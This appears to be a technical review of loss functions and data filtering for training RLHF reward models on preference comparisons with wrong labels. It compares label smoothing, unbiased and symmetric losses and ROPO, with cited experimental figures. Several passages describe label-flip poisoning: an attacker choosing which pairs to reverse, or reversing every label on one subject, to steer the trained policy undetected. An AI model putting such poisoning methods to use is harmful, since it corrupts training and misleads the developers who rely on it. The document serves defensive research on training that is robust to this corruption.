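# Robust losses and sample selection for training reward models on corrupted comparisons

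## Comparisons, reward models and the effect of a wrong label

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's responses, with higher scores for responses that people would judge better. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The reward model learns from comparisons, or pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. Some labels are wrong because an annotator was tired or lacked the knowledge to spot a false answer, or because someone later altered the file. A flip is a comparison whose preferred and rejected responses have been swapped, and the corruption rate, written ε, is the fraction of comparisons with a wrong label. Robust reward training is the attempt to learn a good reward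 model from such data without knowing which labels are wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic recipe in three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Annotators then compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model to their labels. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples new responses from the language model, now called the policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single score.

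In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) write the objective for the last step as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the policy and the model it started from. The KL term is a penalty that limits how far a wrong score can move the policy, but it does not correct the score. A wrong label therefore does its harm indirectly, by distorting the scores given to responses that no annotator saw.

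### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x as

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)),

where r is the score. Only the difference between two scores counts; adding a constant to both changes nothing. The margin m is the model's score for the response labelled better minus its score for the other, so m is negative when the model disagrees with the label. Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood means minimising −log σ(m), which equals

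loss(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)).

The derivative of this loss with respect to m is −σ(−m). Its size, σ(−m), is the gradient weight, which says how hard a comparison pulls on the model in a training step. It is also one minus the probability that the model currently gives to the label. Three margins show the behaviour:

| Margin m | Probability given to the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
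| +3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| +0.1 | 0.525 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

The model has already learned the first comparison, so it now has little effect on training. For the second, the model's predicted preference is close to 50/50. In the third, the scores contradict the label, and the comparison has about twenty times the weight of the first. At a margin of −10, the loss would be about 10, but the weight would rise only to 0.99995.

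The weight never exceeds 1, so one absurd label cannot dominate the others as it could under a squared error, where the gradient keeps growing with the size of the miss. But the weight does not fall again as the disagreement grows. If the model disagrees with a flipped label because hundreds of sound comparisons support the opposite preference, the flip still affects the updates at nearly full strength for as long as training continues. Some alternative losses reduce the weight of such comparisons, among them certain symmetric losses, whose values at m and −m add up to a constant. They also reduce the weight of correct labels on comparisons that the model gets wrong, because these produce the same negative margin as a flip.

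The combined effect of many flips can be calculated for a large group of comparisons so similar that the model gives them all the same score difference d in favour of the truly better response. If a fraction ε of them are flips, the correct labels push d up with strength (1 − ε)σ(−d) and the flips push it down with strength εσ(d). Training settles where the two are equal, at d = log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.2, d is 1.39, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.8. For ε = 0.4, d is 0.41 and the probability is 0.6. Flips spread evenly over the data therefore shrink the score differences without reversing them, as long as ε is below one half. This assumes that the model averages over similar comparisons. A large network that sees only a few comparisons of each kind can memorise individual flips instead.

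It also assumes that the flips are random, but an attacker has no reason to flip labels at random. Random flips come from slips and gaps in knowledge, and their pulls point in many directions and partly cancel. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes an adversary who chooses which labels to reverse in order to steer training towards a particular policy, without having to add many new pairs. Choosing helps the attacker because some flips move the model more than others. Reversing a label replaces a pull of σ(−m) in one direction with a pull of σ(m) in the other, a total change of exactly 1 whatever the margin. How far the parameters then move depends on how much the two responses differ in the features that the model uses. An attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels can choose the pairs with the largest differences,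 or pairs that all bear on one subject. Ordinary tests may not detect the effect. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), which injected poisoned pairs rather than flipping existing ones, reports that reward models trained on the poisoned data kept their accuracy on clean comparisons.

Natural labeling errors may be more common in some comparisons than in others. Xu and colleagues make the probability of a flipped label depend on the length of the responses, how predictable their text is and how far apart their scores are. They reason that long or convoluted answers are harder to judge.

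### How many labels are wrong

Papers on robust training often state that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) says that this share of pairs in open-source datasets may be corrupted. It cites three earlier works for the figure, but none of them counted wrong labels in those datasets.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, support the range with a table of published figures. Most rows show how often an AI judge or a reward model departed from the reference preferences. The only row about people, 19–37%, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Gao and colleagues attribute those judgements to crowd workers, but the 58 labelers were mostly graduate students, whom the original study counted as experts. On the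 first turn of the test conversations, two randomly chosen people agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, and 63% of the time when ties counted as votes. Subtracting these from 100 gives 19 and 37, so these two figures measure how often two people disagreed, and the higher one includes cases where one person saw a tie and the other did not.

The third work, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), cites agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions from earlier studies. In its own experiments, the researchers introduced the wrong labels themselves.

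The disagreement rate overstates the error rate even when a right answer exists. If two annotators each err independently with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), because they disagree only when one is right and the other wrong. A disagreement rate of 19% corresponds to an error rate of about 11%, and a rate of 27% to about 16%. Errors that annotators share, such as a common weakness for long answers, would make the true error rate higher than these estimates because they don't produce disagreement.

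Often a comparison has no right answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged every pair. Setting aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, they found opposed preferences in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read a sample of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Mistakes in the responses contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Verbosity contributed to 38% and 44% respectively, and an ambiguous prompt to about a fifth in both datasets. When a comparison has no right answer, a training method that treats the minority vote as corruption discards a real preference.

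Another kind of estimate uses a model in place of the second annotator. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a model's labels differed from 25% of those in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of dialogues, and from 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers reversed all of these labels and trained policies on the original and reversed versions with DPO (a method that skips the separate reward model, explained below). The policies trained on the reversed labels did better, which suggests that the reversal corrected more labels than it spoiled. If so, more than half of the reversed labels had been wrong, and the error rate was above 12.5% in HH-RLHF and 10% in TL;DR, plus any errors the model had learned. For explicit reward models, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of comparisons with the lowest preference strength significantly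 hurt test performance, and attributes this to inconsistent annotation.

An error rate in the teens fits these numbers better than 40% does, though none of them comes from checking human labels against a trusted answer. Researchers usually use higher rates in experiments to test methods under harsh conditions. Yang and colleagues, for example, flip 30% of their training labels and describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are.

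### What random corruption does to a reward model

Shen and colleagues trained explicit Bradley–Terry reward models, from 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on four public datasets with labels swapped at random. They report that performance holds until 30 to 40% of the labels are flipped, while the predicted probabilities move towards 0.5, as the balance of pulls would suggest. This slightly overstates how well performance holds. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but guessing scores 50% on this test, so a model with a best accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing.

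How much accuracy a reward model loses to flipped labels also depends on the dataset. Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested ordinary reward models on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses first. Models trained on HH-RLHF scored 66.5% with no added flips, 65.8% with 20% and 64.4% with 40%. Models trained on Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, scored 83.9%, 69.4% and 60.6% under the same conditions. The drop was probably larger for Skywork-Reward because its cleaner labels gave the models a higher starting accuracy.

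In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a finer series on HelpSteer2 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Labels in this dataset run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better), and the researchers replaced a growing share of them with uniform random draws from the same seven values. A random draw reverses a preference only three times in seven. It produces a tie one time in seven and otherwise keeps the original direction. The middle column below accounts for this.

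| Labels replaced | Preferences actually reversed | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | about 11% | 0.804 |
| 50% | about 21% | 0.757 |
| 75% | about 32% | 0.722 |
| 100% | about 43% | 0.532 |

At the 50% setting, about one preference in five was reversed, and the model lost 8.6 points. This is moderate damage from untargeted noise, at a rate not far above the estimates for natural error. The safety score fell only from 0.897 to 0.878, while reasoning fell from 0.804 to 0.619. Reasoning then recovered to 0.724 at the 75% setting, so individual scores vary considerably between runs. Labels that were wrong in degree but not in direction did little harm. In a companion series, the researchers moved every label up or down by one level, which can create a tie but never reverses a preference, and the average stayed at 0.846.

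This model used an ordinal loss, which learns thresholds between the seven levels, instead of the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so the figures may not transfer exactly. But the pull of a single comparison under the ordinal loss is also capped at 1 and stays high under strong disagreement, so there is no obvious reason to expect a different pattern.

### DPO and the places where a method can act

Many experiments on wrong labels use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. As Xu and colleagues explain, the policy that maximises the penalised objective above for a given reward r is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the starting model. Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the difference between the scores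 of two responses to the same prompt. The log-ratio therefore serves as an implicit reward. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves the formula and the gradient weight σ(−m) unchanged, with m now the difference between two log-ratios. A remedy designed for one setting usually has a direct counterpart in the other, but the evidence transfers less easily because a DPO experiment tests the policy and has no separate reward model whose accuracy one could measure.

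Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on comparisons of summaries and dialogues with simulated label errors. At noise rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the policy's win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The often-quoted finding that ten points of noise can lower performance by thirty points comes from this higher range.

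In both settings, one training step moves the parameters in the direction

Σ wᵢ · |ℓ′(mᵢ)| · ∇mᵢ, summed over the comparisons i in a set S.

Ordinary training puts every comparison in S, sets every weight wᵢ to 1 and uses the Bradley–Terry loss for ℓ, so that |ℓ′(mᵢ)| is σ(−mᵢ). A robust method can change the loss so that extreme disagreement has less influence, leave suspicious comparisons out of S, or keep every comparison and change the weights wᵢ. Xu and colleagues group the existing methods similarly, but they put selection and reweighting in one family and add another that fits an explicit model of the noise alongside the reward, which in practice also changes the loss. Most of these methods identify suspicious comparisons using the margins of a model trained on data that includes the flipped labels, and Zhang, Jing and colleagues warn that a model that selects its own training data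 this way can reinforce its own errors.

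## Bounded and noise-corrected losses

The simplest robust methods keep every comparison and change only the loss, so they add almost no computation to training. Some assume that labels flip at random with a known probability ε and correct the Bradley–Terry loss for these flips. Others replace the Bradley–Terry loss with one that has the same minimizer for any ε below one half. Below, ℓ(m) is the Bradley–Terry loss log(1 + exp(−m)) unless stated otherwise.

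### Corrections for a known flip rate

Suppose that a reward model gives probability σ(m) to a preference. If labels flip at rate ε, the matching label appears in the data with probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m): either the preference holds and the label is correct, or the opposite preference holds and the label is a flip. Maximum likelihood then means minimising

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from this loss and show that a simpler one is never smaller:

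(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m).

This loss is label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* used the same loss for explicit reward models. The gradient weight becomes σ(−m) − ε, which is zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Above that margin, the comparison pulls the two scores back together. Label smoothing therefore stops the model from growing more and more certain about a single label, which limits memorisation. It does little to reduce the influence of a flipped label that the model already disagrees with. At m = −3 and ε = 0.2, the weight falls only from 0.953 to 0.753.

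Label smoothing doesn't correct the average effect of flips. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers the predicted probability to 0.8 under the ordinary loss, and smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers it further, to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. With both rates at 0.4, the probability is 0.52, compared with 0.6 under the ordinary loss. The responses stay in the same order, but their scores are almost equal.

The likelihood loss that Chowdhury and colleagues started from seems better in theory. It cannot exceed −log ε, which is 1.61 for ε = 0.2, and its gradient weight falls towards zero when the model strongly disagrees with the label. With enough data and a flexible model, minimising it recovers the clean preference probability. Chowdhury and colleagues left it out of their experiments. They set it aside because its average value differs from that of the clean loss, although both losses have their minimum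 in the same place.

They propose this loss instead:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The noise-corrected loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random label flips equals the clean loss. Let m be a comparison's margin under the correct label. With probability 1 − ε, the label is correct and the numerator of the corrected loss is (1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m). With probability ε, the label is flipped, the margin becomes −m, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m). When the two numerators are weighted by their probabilities and added, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel, which leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m). Dividing by the denominator, 1 − 2ε, gives ℓ(m).

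For the Bradley–Terry loss, ℓ(m) − ℓ(−m) = −m, so the unbiased loss simplifies to

ℓ(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]·m.

This is the ordinary loss plus a linear term that favours a larger margin. At ε = 0.4 the extra term is −2m, and the gradient weight lies between 2 and 3 for every comparison. The term also increases the margin on flipped comparisons, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, but they rely on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones.

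The extra term also removes the loss's lower bound. At ε = 0.4 and a margin of 10, the loss is about −20, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. A network large enough to fit every comparison separately can lower the loss without limit by increasing every margin in the direction of the observed label, even when that label is flipped. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't rule this out, because it averages over the flips for a fixed model, whereas training fits the model to one set of flips. The analysis in *Provably Robust DPO* assumes bounded parameters. In practice, a developer has to rely on early stopping or regularisation.

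Even where the correction works, it amplifies sampling error. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is 1.25 at ε = 0.1, 1.67 at 0.2, 2.5 at 0.3 and 5 at 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the estimation error of a policy with d parameters, trained on n comparisons, is at most on the order of √(d/n) times this factor. The proof covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the factor, so at ε = 0.4 a developer would need about 25 times as many comparisons as with clean labels.

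In their main experiment, a GPT-2 model continued the opening words of film reviews, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards clearly differed, flipped 40% of the labels and trained on 10,000 comparisons. They tested explicit reward models by training policies with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), and applied each loss to DPO as well. The table gives the mean true reward of the resulting policies.

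| Training | Explicit reward model and PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary loss, 40% flips | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing, 40% flips | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Unbiased loss, 40% flips | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The unbiased loss did best in both settings, while label smoothing helped the explicit reward model and hurt DPO. The conditions suited the unbiased loss because the flips were random and the experimenters knew their rate. The models also had little opportunity to memorise the comparisons, because training ran for 1,000 steps of 16 comparisons and used each one less than twice on average.

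The flip rate in HH-RLHF was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 for the unbiased loss in DPO and found that 0.1 worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the unbiased loss improved the win rate over the starting policy by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing. They also used 0.1 for label smoothing, without tuning it separately.

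### Symmetric losses

A symmetric loss avoids the need to know ε. Let ℓ now be any loss with ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = C for every m, and let R be its average over correctly labelled comparisons. If each label flips with probability ε, the expected loss on the noisy data is the average of

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε[C − ℓ(m)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εC,

which is (1 − 2ε)R + εC. For ε below one half, this is a positive multiple of the clean risk plus a constant, so the same model minimises both. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't have this property, because ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) grows with the size of the margin.

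The result describes where the minimum lies with unlimited data. At ε = 0.4, differences in expected loss between models still shrink to a fifth of their clean size, while the random variation in a finite sample doesn't shrink with them.

The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), is the usual choice. It lies between 0 and 1, and its values at m and −m sum to 1. Its gradient weight is σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.25 at m = 0 and about 0.045 at both +3 and −3. The Bradley–Terry loss has a weight of 0.953 at −3, about 21 times as much. With the sigmoid loss, a flipped label therefore has little effect on further training when the model gives it a large negative margin.

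The same is true of a correct label with that margin, such as one that marks a short answer as better when the model has learned to favour long ones. The result therefore depends heavily on what the model learns first. Early in training, when margins are near zero, all comparisons strongly influence the model. Those that disagree with the pattern it learns then lose their influence, whether or not their labels are right.

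The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 at m = −1 to 0 at m = 1 and gives no weight to comparisons outside that range. The unhinged loss, 1 − m, is symmetric but unbounded, and it gives every comparison the same weight.

### When flip rates differ between comparisons

The derivation requires the same ε for every comparison. If comparison i has its own flip rate εᵢ, the noisy risk is the average of (1 − 2εᵢ)ℓ(mᵢ) plus a constant. A comparison that annotators get wrong 45% of the time has a ninth of the weight of one they get wrong 5% of the time. A sufficiently flexible model could still learn both, but a model with limited capacity will fit the easier one better. Where εᵢ exceeds one half, the weight is negative, and training favours the wrong order.

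By flipping only a small share of a dataset's labels, an attacker can make a reward model trained with a symmetric loss learn the reversed preference on one subject. If 5% of the dataset concerns that subject and the attacker reverses all of those labels, the overall corruption rate is only 5%, but the noisy risk on that subject is the clean risk with its sign reversed, plus a constant. Reliability can also be uneven without an attacker, and *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists varying expertise and inconsistent instructions among the natural causes.

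Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, argue that symmetric losses can handle label noise whose flip rate depends on whether the first or the second response is better. Swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves a comparison's meaning unchanged, so they average the two rates and treat the noise as uniform. A later version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, keeps this claim.

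The argument works for an annotator who tends to pick whichever response comes first, if the order of the responses is random. It doesn't work for an example that Nishimori and colleagues give, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. That annotator is wrong exactly when GPT-3.5's answer is better, so the error depends on the content of the pair, and shuffling the positions cannot make it uniform. The example also falls outside their formal model, which requires both rates to be below one half. They acknowledge that their analysis excludes errors that depend on the individual comparison, such as confusion between two similar responses.

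### From correct rankings to better policies

Nishimori and colleagues also connect the choice of loss to the policy. They first show that a reward model only has to rank every pair of responses correctly for the policy to improve. The factor exp(r/β) in the optimal policy then moves probability from worse responses to better ones, which raises the average true reward above that of the starting policy.

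The second theorem concerns classification-calibrated losses, which are minimised by predicting the more probable label. Minimising such a loss ranks responses correctly if the majority preference agrees with the true reward and every pair of responses can occur in the data. The common symmetric losses are classification-calibrated. Uniform random label flips don't change which solution minimises them, so training on labels with this noise still leads to a better policy.

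The Bradley–Terry loss is also classification-calibrated, and flipping labels at a uniform rate below one half never changes which label is more probable, so the same guarantee holds for ordinary training on flipped data. Any practical advantage of symmetric losses must come from finite data or limited models, which the theorems don't cover. The theorems also guarantee only that the policy improves on its starting point, not by how much.

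Unlike the ordinary loss, symmetric losses do not preserve the strength of a preference. If a fraction q of people prefer one response, the expected sigmoid loss is q − (2q − 1)σ(d), where d is the score difference in its favour. For any q above one half, this loss keeps falling as d grows, so a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split both push d up without limit. Nishimori and colleagues note that no symmetric loss can recover exact reward values. This matters for an explicit reward model because the policy depends on the sizes of the score differences as well as their order.

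The first experiment trained explicit reward models on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The digit's value served as the true reward, and the test measured how often the model scored the larger digit higher.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
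| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The ramp and sigmoid losses led by more than ten points at both flip rates. They also led slightly without added flips, perhaps because the labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula and so already contained errors. If all digits are equally common, about 9% of the unflipped labels contradict the digits. The models trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on only 10,000 pairs, so those using the ordinary loss had ample opportunity to memorise flips. Developers usually train language reward models for only one or two epochs, so the gap should be smaller for those models.

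The second experiment used the losses for DPO-style training of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, for one epoch, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The gap was indeed smaller. On HH-RLHF with 40% flips, the win rate was 82.1% for the sigmoid loss, 79.7% for the ramp loss and 79.6% for DPO. On UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses, it was 60.7% for the sigmoid loss and 55.5% for DPO. The sigmoid loss was already ahead of DPO without added flips, by 1.3 points on HH-RLHF and 3.0 on UltraFeedback, so only about half of its lead at 40% can come from resistance to the added flips. Nishimori and colleagues averaged over ten random seeds, but the seeds varied only the sampling of responses, so their significance tests leave out differences between training runs.

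The same paper also tested the unbiased loss with the true flip rate, and it scored almost the same as DPO. However, the experiment may not have tested the unbiased loss correctly, because the paper's appendix prints the formula with a plus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues have a minus. The plus sign would make the loss a rescaled form of label smoothing.

### ROPO

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, combine a partly bounded loss with a filter and a way of replacing the comparisons that the filter removes. They developed the method for DPO. Its loss is a mixture of the Bradley–Terry and sigmoid losses:

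[4α/(1 + α)²]·ℓ(m) + [4α²/(1 + α)²]·σ(−m).

The sigmoid part has α times the weight of the other part, and the common factor makes the largest gradient weight equal to 1. With α = 14, the value used in most experiments, the two coefficients are 0.249 and 3.484. The table compares the gradient weights of the losses in this section, with ε = 0.2 where a loss needs it. A negative weight means that the comparison lowers the margin.

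| Loss | m = +3 | m = 0 | m = −3 | m = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Label smoothing | −0.153 | 0.300 | 0.753 | 0.800 |
| Unbiased | 0.381 | 0.833 | 1.286 | 1.333 |
| Noisy-label likelihood | 0.035 | 0.300 | 0.119 | 0.000 |
| Sigmoid | 0.045 | 0.250 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| ROPO (α = 14) | 0.169 | 0.996 | 0.394 | 0.249 |

Under ROPO, a comparison keeps about a quarter of the maximum pull however strongly the model disagrees with it. Liang and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry part because, they argue, it leads to less extreme probabilities, which may protect minority preferences, and because stronger weights on contradicted labels may help when the data are clean. Including this part makes the mixture neither bounded nor symmetric, and their proof that random flips leave the best solution unchanged applies only to the sigmoid part.

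ROPO filters the data in rounds. After a period of training, it removes the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss and continues training on the rest. Liang and colleagues derive this rule by giving each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, fixing the sum of the weights and minimising the weighted loss. The best weights are all 0 or 1, and the comparisons with the lowest losses get a weight of 1. The procedure converges because no round can increase the weighted loss, but this guarantees only a good fit to the remaining labels, not that the filter removed the flipped comparisons.

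Liang and colleagues argue that the sigmoid part of the ROPO loss makes flips easier to find. For any one model, however, the Bradley–Terry, sigmoid and ROPO losses all fall as the margin rises, so they rank the comparisons in the same order and remove the same 20%. Any advantage must come from training, which can produce a model whose margins separate flips from correct labels more clearly. Liang and colleagues observed this with Llama-2-7B on TL;DR. Among the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss, 60% were flips after training with ROPO and about 34% after training with DPO. The other 40% of the comparisons that the filter would remove after ROPO training had kept their original labels.

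Removing a comparison also removes its prompt, which may be important. For each removed comparison, ROPO therefore generates three new responses with the current policy. It pairs each with both original responses, marks the original as better in all six pairs and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the training data. This assumes that the policy's responses are worse than the originals, which is doubtful on TL;DR because GPT-4 preferred the final ROPO policies' summaries to the dataset's preferred summaries more than three quarters of the time. The step also needs a model that generates responses, which a developer training an explicit reward model would have to supply.

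In the paper's experiments, ROPO was much more robust to flipped preferences than DPO. On TL;DR, the win rate of a Llama-2-7B policy trained with DPO fell from 56.8% without added flips to 35.2% with 40% flips, while with ROPO it was 78.8% without added flips and 79.2% with 40%. Training for several epochs explains part of the difference. With 20% flips, a Mistral-7B policy's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, as one would expect if the policy was memorising flips. Under ROPO, it rose from 68.8% to 77.8%.

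An experiment with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback shows what each part of the method adds:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filter and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Judging by the table, the loss is the most effective part, though Liang and colleagues say the filter is. At 40% flips, the loss alone adds 3.7 points over DPO, the filter adds another 1.7, and the new responses subtract 0.4. The first column is a weaker comparison than the other two because its DPO figure, without added flips, comes from an earlier publication and not their own training run. In the conference version of *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the method also beat all baselines under four other noise settings, which they describe as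 practical.

### The same losses in explicit reward models

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of these losses in explicit reward models, using them as baselines for their method, collaborative reward modeling. They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward. The reward-model objective they list for ROPO contains only the loss. The averages below combine RewardBench accuracy for all three training sets with accuracy on held-out comparisons for HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

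| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 72.56 | 67.82 | 62.83 |
| Label smoothing | 72.55 | 69.92 | 61.90 |
| Unbiased | 74.12 | 70.00 | 62.31 |
| ROPO | 73.17 | 69.66 | 57.72 |

At 20% flips, all three robust losses beat the ordinary loss by about two points. At 40%, where they should help most, all three score below it. One entry in the ordinary loss's 40% average may be a copying error, because its RewardBench scores for UltraFeedback with 40% flips match those for HH-RLHF with no flips in every category. With that column left out for all four losses, the ordinary loss still has the highest average, at 61.9, followed by the unbiased loss at 60.3, label smoothing at 60.2 and ROPO at 58.3.

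The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. With 40% flips on HH-RLHF, the ROPO model scored 52.8% on held-out comparisons and 51.3% on RewardBench, which is close to guessing. On Skywork-Reward at the same flip rate, it scored 64.0% on RewardBench, the best of the four losses and 3.4 points above the ordinary loss. The unbiased loss scored highest on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback. No loss was reliably best. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between training runs, so a difference of one or two points may be chance.

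ROPO nearly failed on HH-RLHF, in contrast to its results in DPO, and the difference may come partly from where training starts. A DPO policy begins as a copy of its reference model, so every margin starts at exactly 0, where ROPO's gradient weight is almost at its maximum. An explicit reward model begins with a new scoring layer, so its initial margins can be well away from zero. A comparison that starts with a strongly negative margin then has less influence from the first step, even if its label is correct. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models. The value of α may also contribute, since one that suits DPO's log-ratios may not suit unrestricted scores.

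When Zhang and colleagues applied the losses to DPO, the unbiased loss was the best baseline, with an average win rate of 71.6% across three tasks and three flip rates, counting a tie as half a win. They also trained explicit reward models on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, but did not describe adding any flips. The models trained with the three robust losses scored between 70.2% and 71.3% on RewardBench, compared with 68.6% for the ordinary loss. In explicit reward models, the most consistent benefit of these losses is a modest gain at low or moderate noise.

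### Choosing the settings

Zhang and colleagues don't state which ε or α they used for the baselines, which makes the 40% results hard to interpret. The unbiased loss is especially sensitive to a wrong flip rate. If a fraction q of the observed labels favour one response and the developer assumes a flip rate a, the loss leads to a predicted probability of (q − a)/(1 − 2a). If 70% of people truly prefer that response and the actual flip rate is 0.1, q is 0.66. Assuming a = 0.1 then recovers 0.7, but assuming 0.4 gives 1.3, which is impossible for a probability, so the margin grows without limit. Assuming too low a rate does less damage. With an actual rate of 0.4 and an assumed rate of 0.1, the prediction is 0.55, slightly above the 0.54 from the ordinary loss.

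A wrong rate may explain some of the disagreement between papers, but not all of it. Liang and colleagues tested label smoothing and the unbiased loss in DPO, tuning ε separately for each dataset and flip rate, and still found no stable benefit from either loss. Their appendix prints label smoothing with its two weights swapped, which would train the policy towards the rejected response, so their results for that loss deserve some caution.

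Instead of the flip rate, ROPO needs values for α and the fraction of comparisons to remove. Liang and colleagues chose α = 14 and a fraction of 20% on data without added flips, then kept both values at every flip rate. A smaller α worked better for dialogue and a larger one for summaries, though the differences were modest. The fixed fraction is a greater limitation, as they acknowledge. With 40% flips, a perfect filter that removes 20% of the data would leave half of the flips, which would make up a quarter of the remaining data. On clean data, the same filter would discard a fifth of the correct comparisons.

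A developer can choose these settings by accuracy on held-out comparisons even if some of the held-out labels are flipped. A reward model with true accuracy A has an expected score of ε + (1 − 2ε)A against labels that flip at random with probability ε, so the better model still has the higher expected score. But at ε = 0.4, a true difference of five points shrinks to one point, which is about the size of the random error on a test of 2,000 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate the flip rate. Relabelling is even more useful against an attacker, because a reward model that has learned the attacker's preferences will score well on held-out comparisons if they come from the same altered file.

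## Trimmed likelihood and sparse-outlier models

ROPO's filter, which removes the fifth of the comparisons with the highest loss, is a recent version of an old statistical idea. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, trace the practice of discarding the worst-fitting observations back to the mathematician Legendre. The trimmed estimator states the idea precisely. A developer who believes that a fraction ε of N comparisons is wrong looks for the reward model and the set S of (1 − ε)N comparisons that together give the highest likelihood. With the Bradley–Terry loss ℓ, this means minimising

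Σ ℓ(mᵢ), summed over the comparisons i in S,

over both the model's parameters and the choice of S. The remaining εN comparisons have no influence at all. The estimator doesn't assume that the flips are random, only that they are few and fit worse than the correct labels do.

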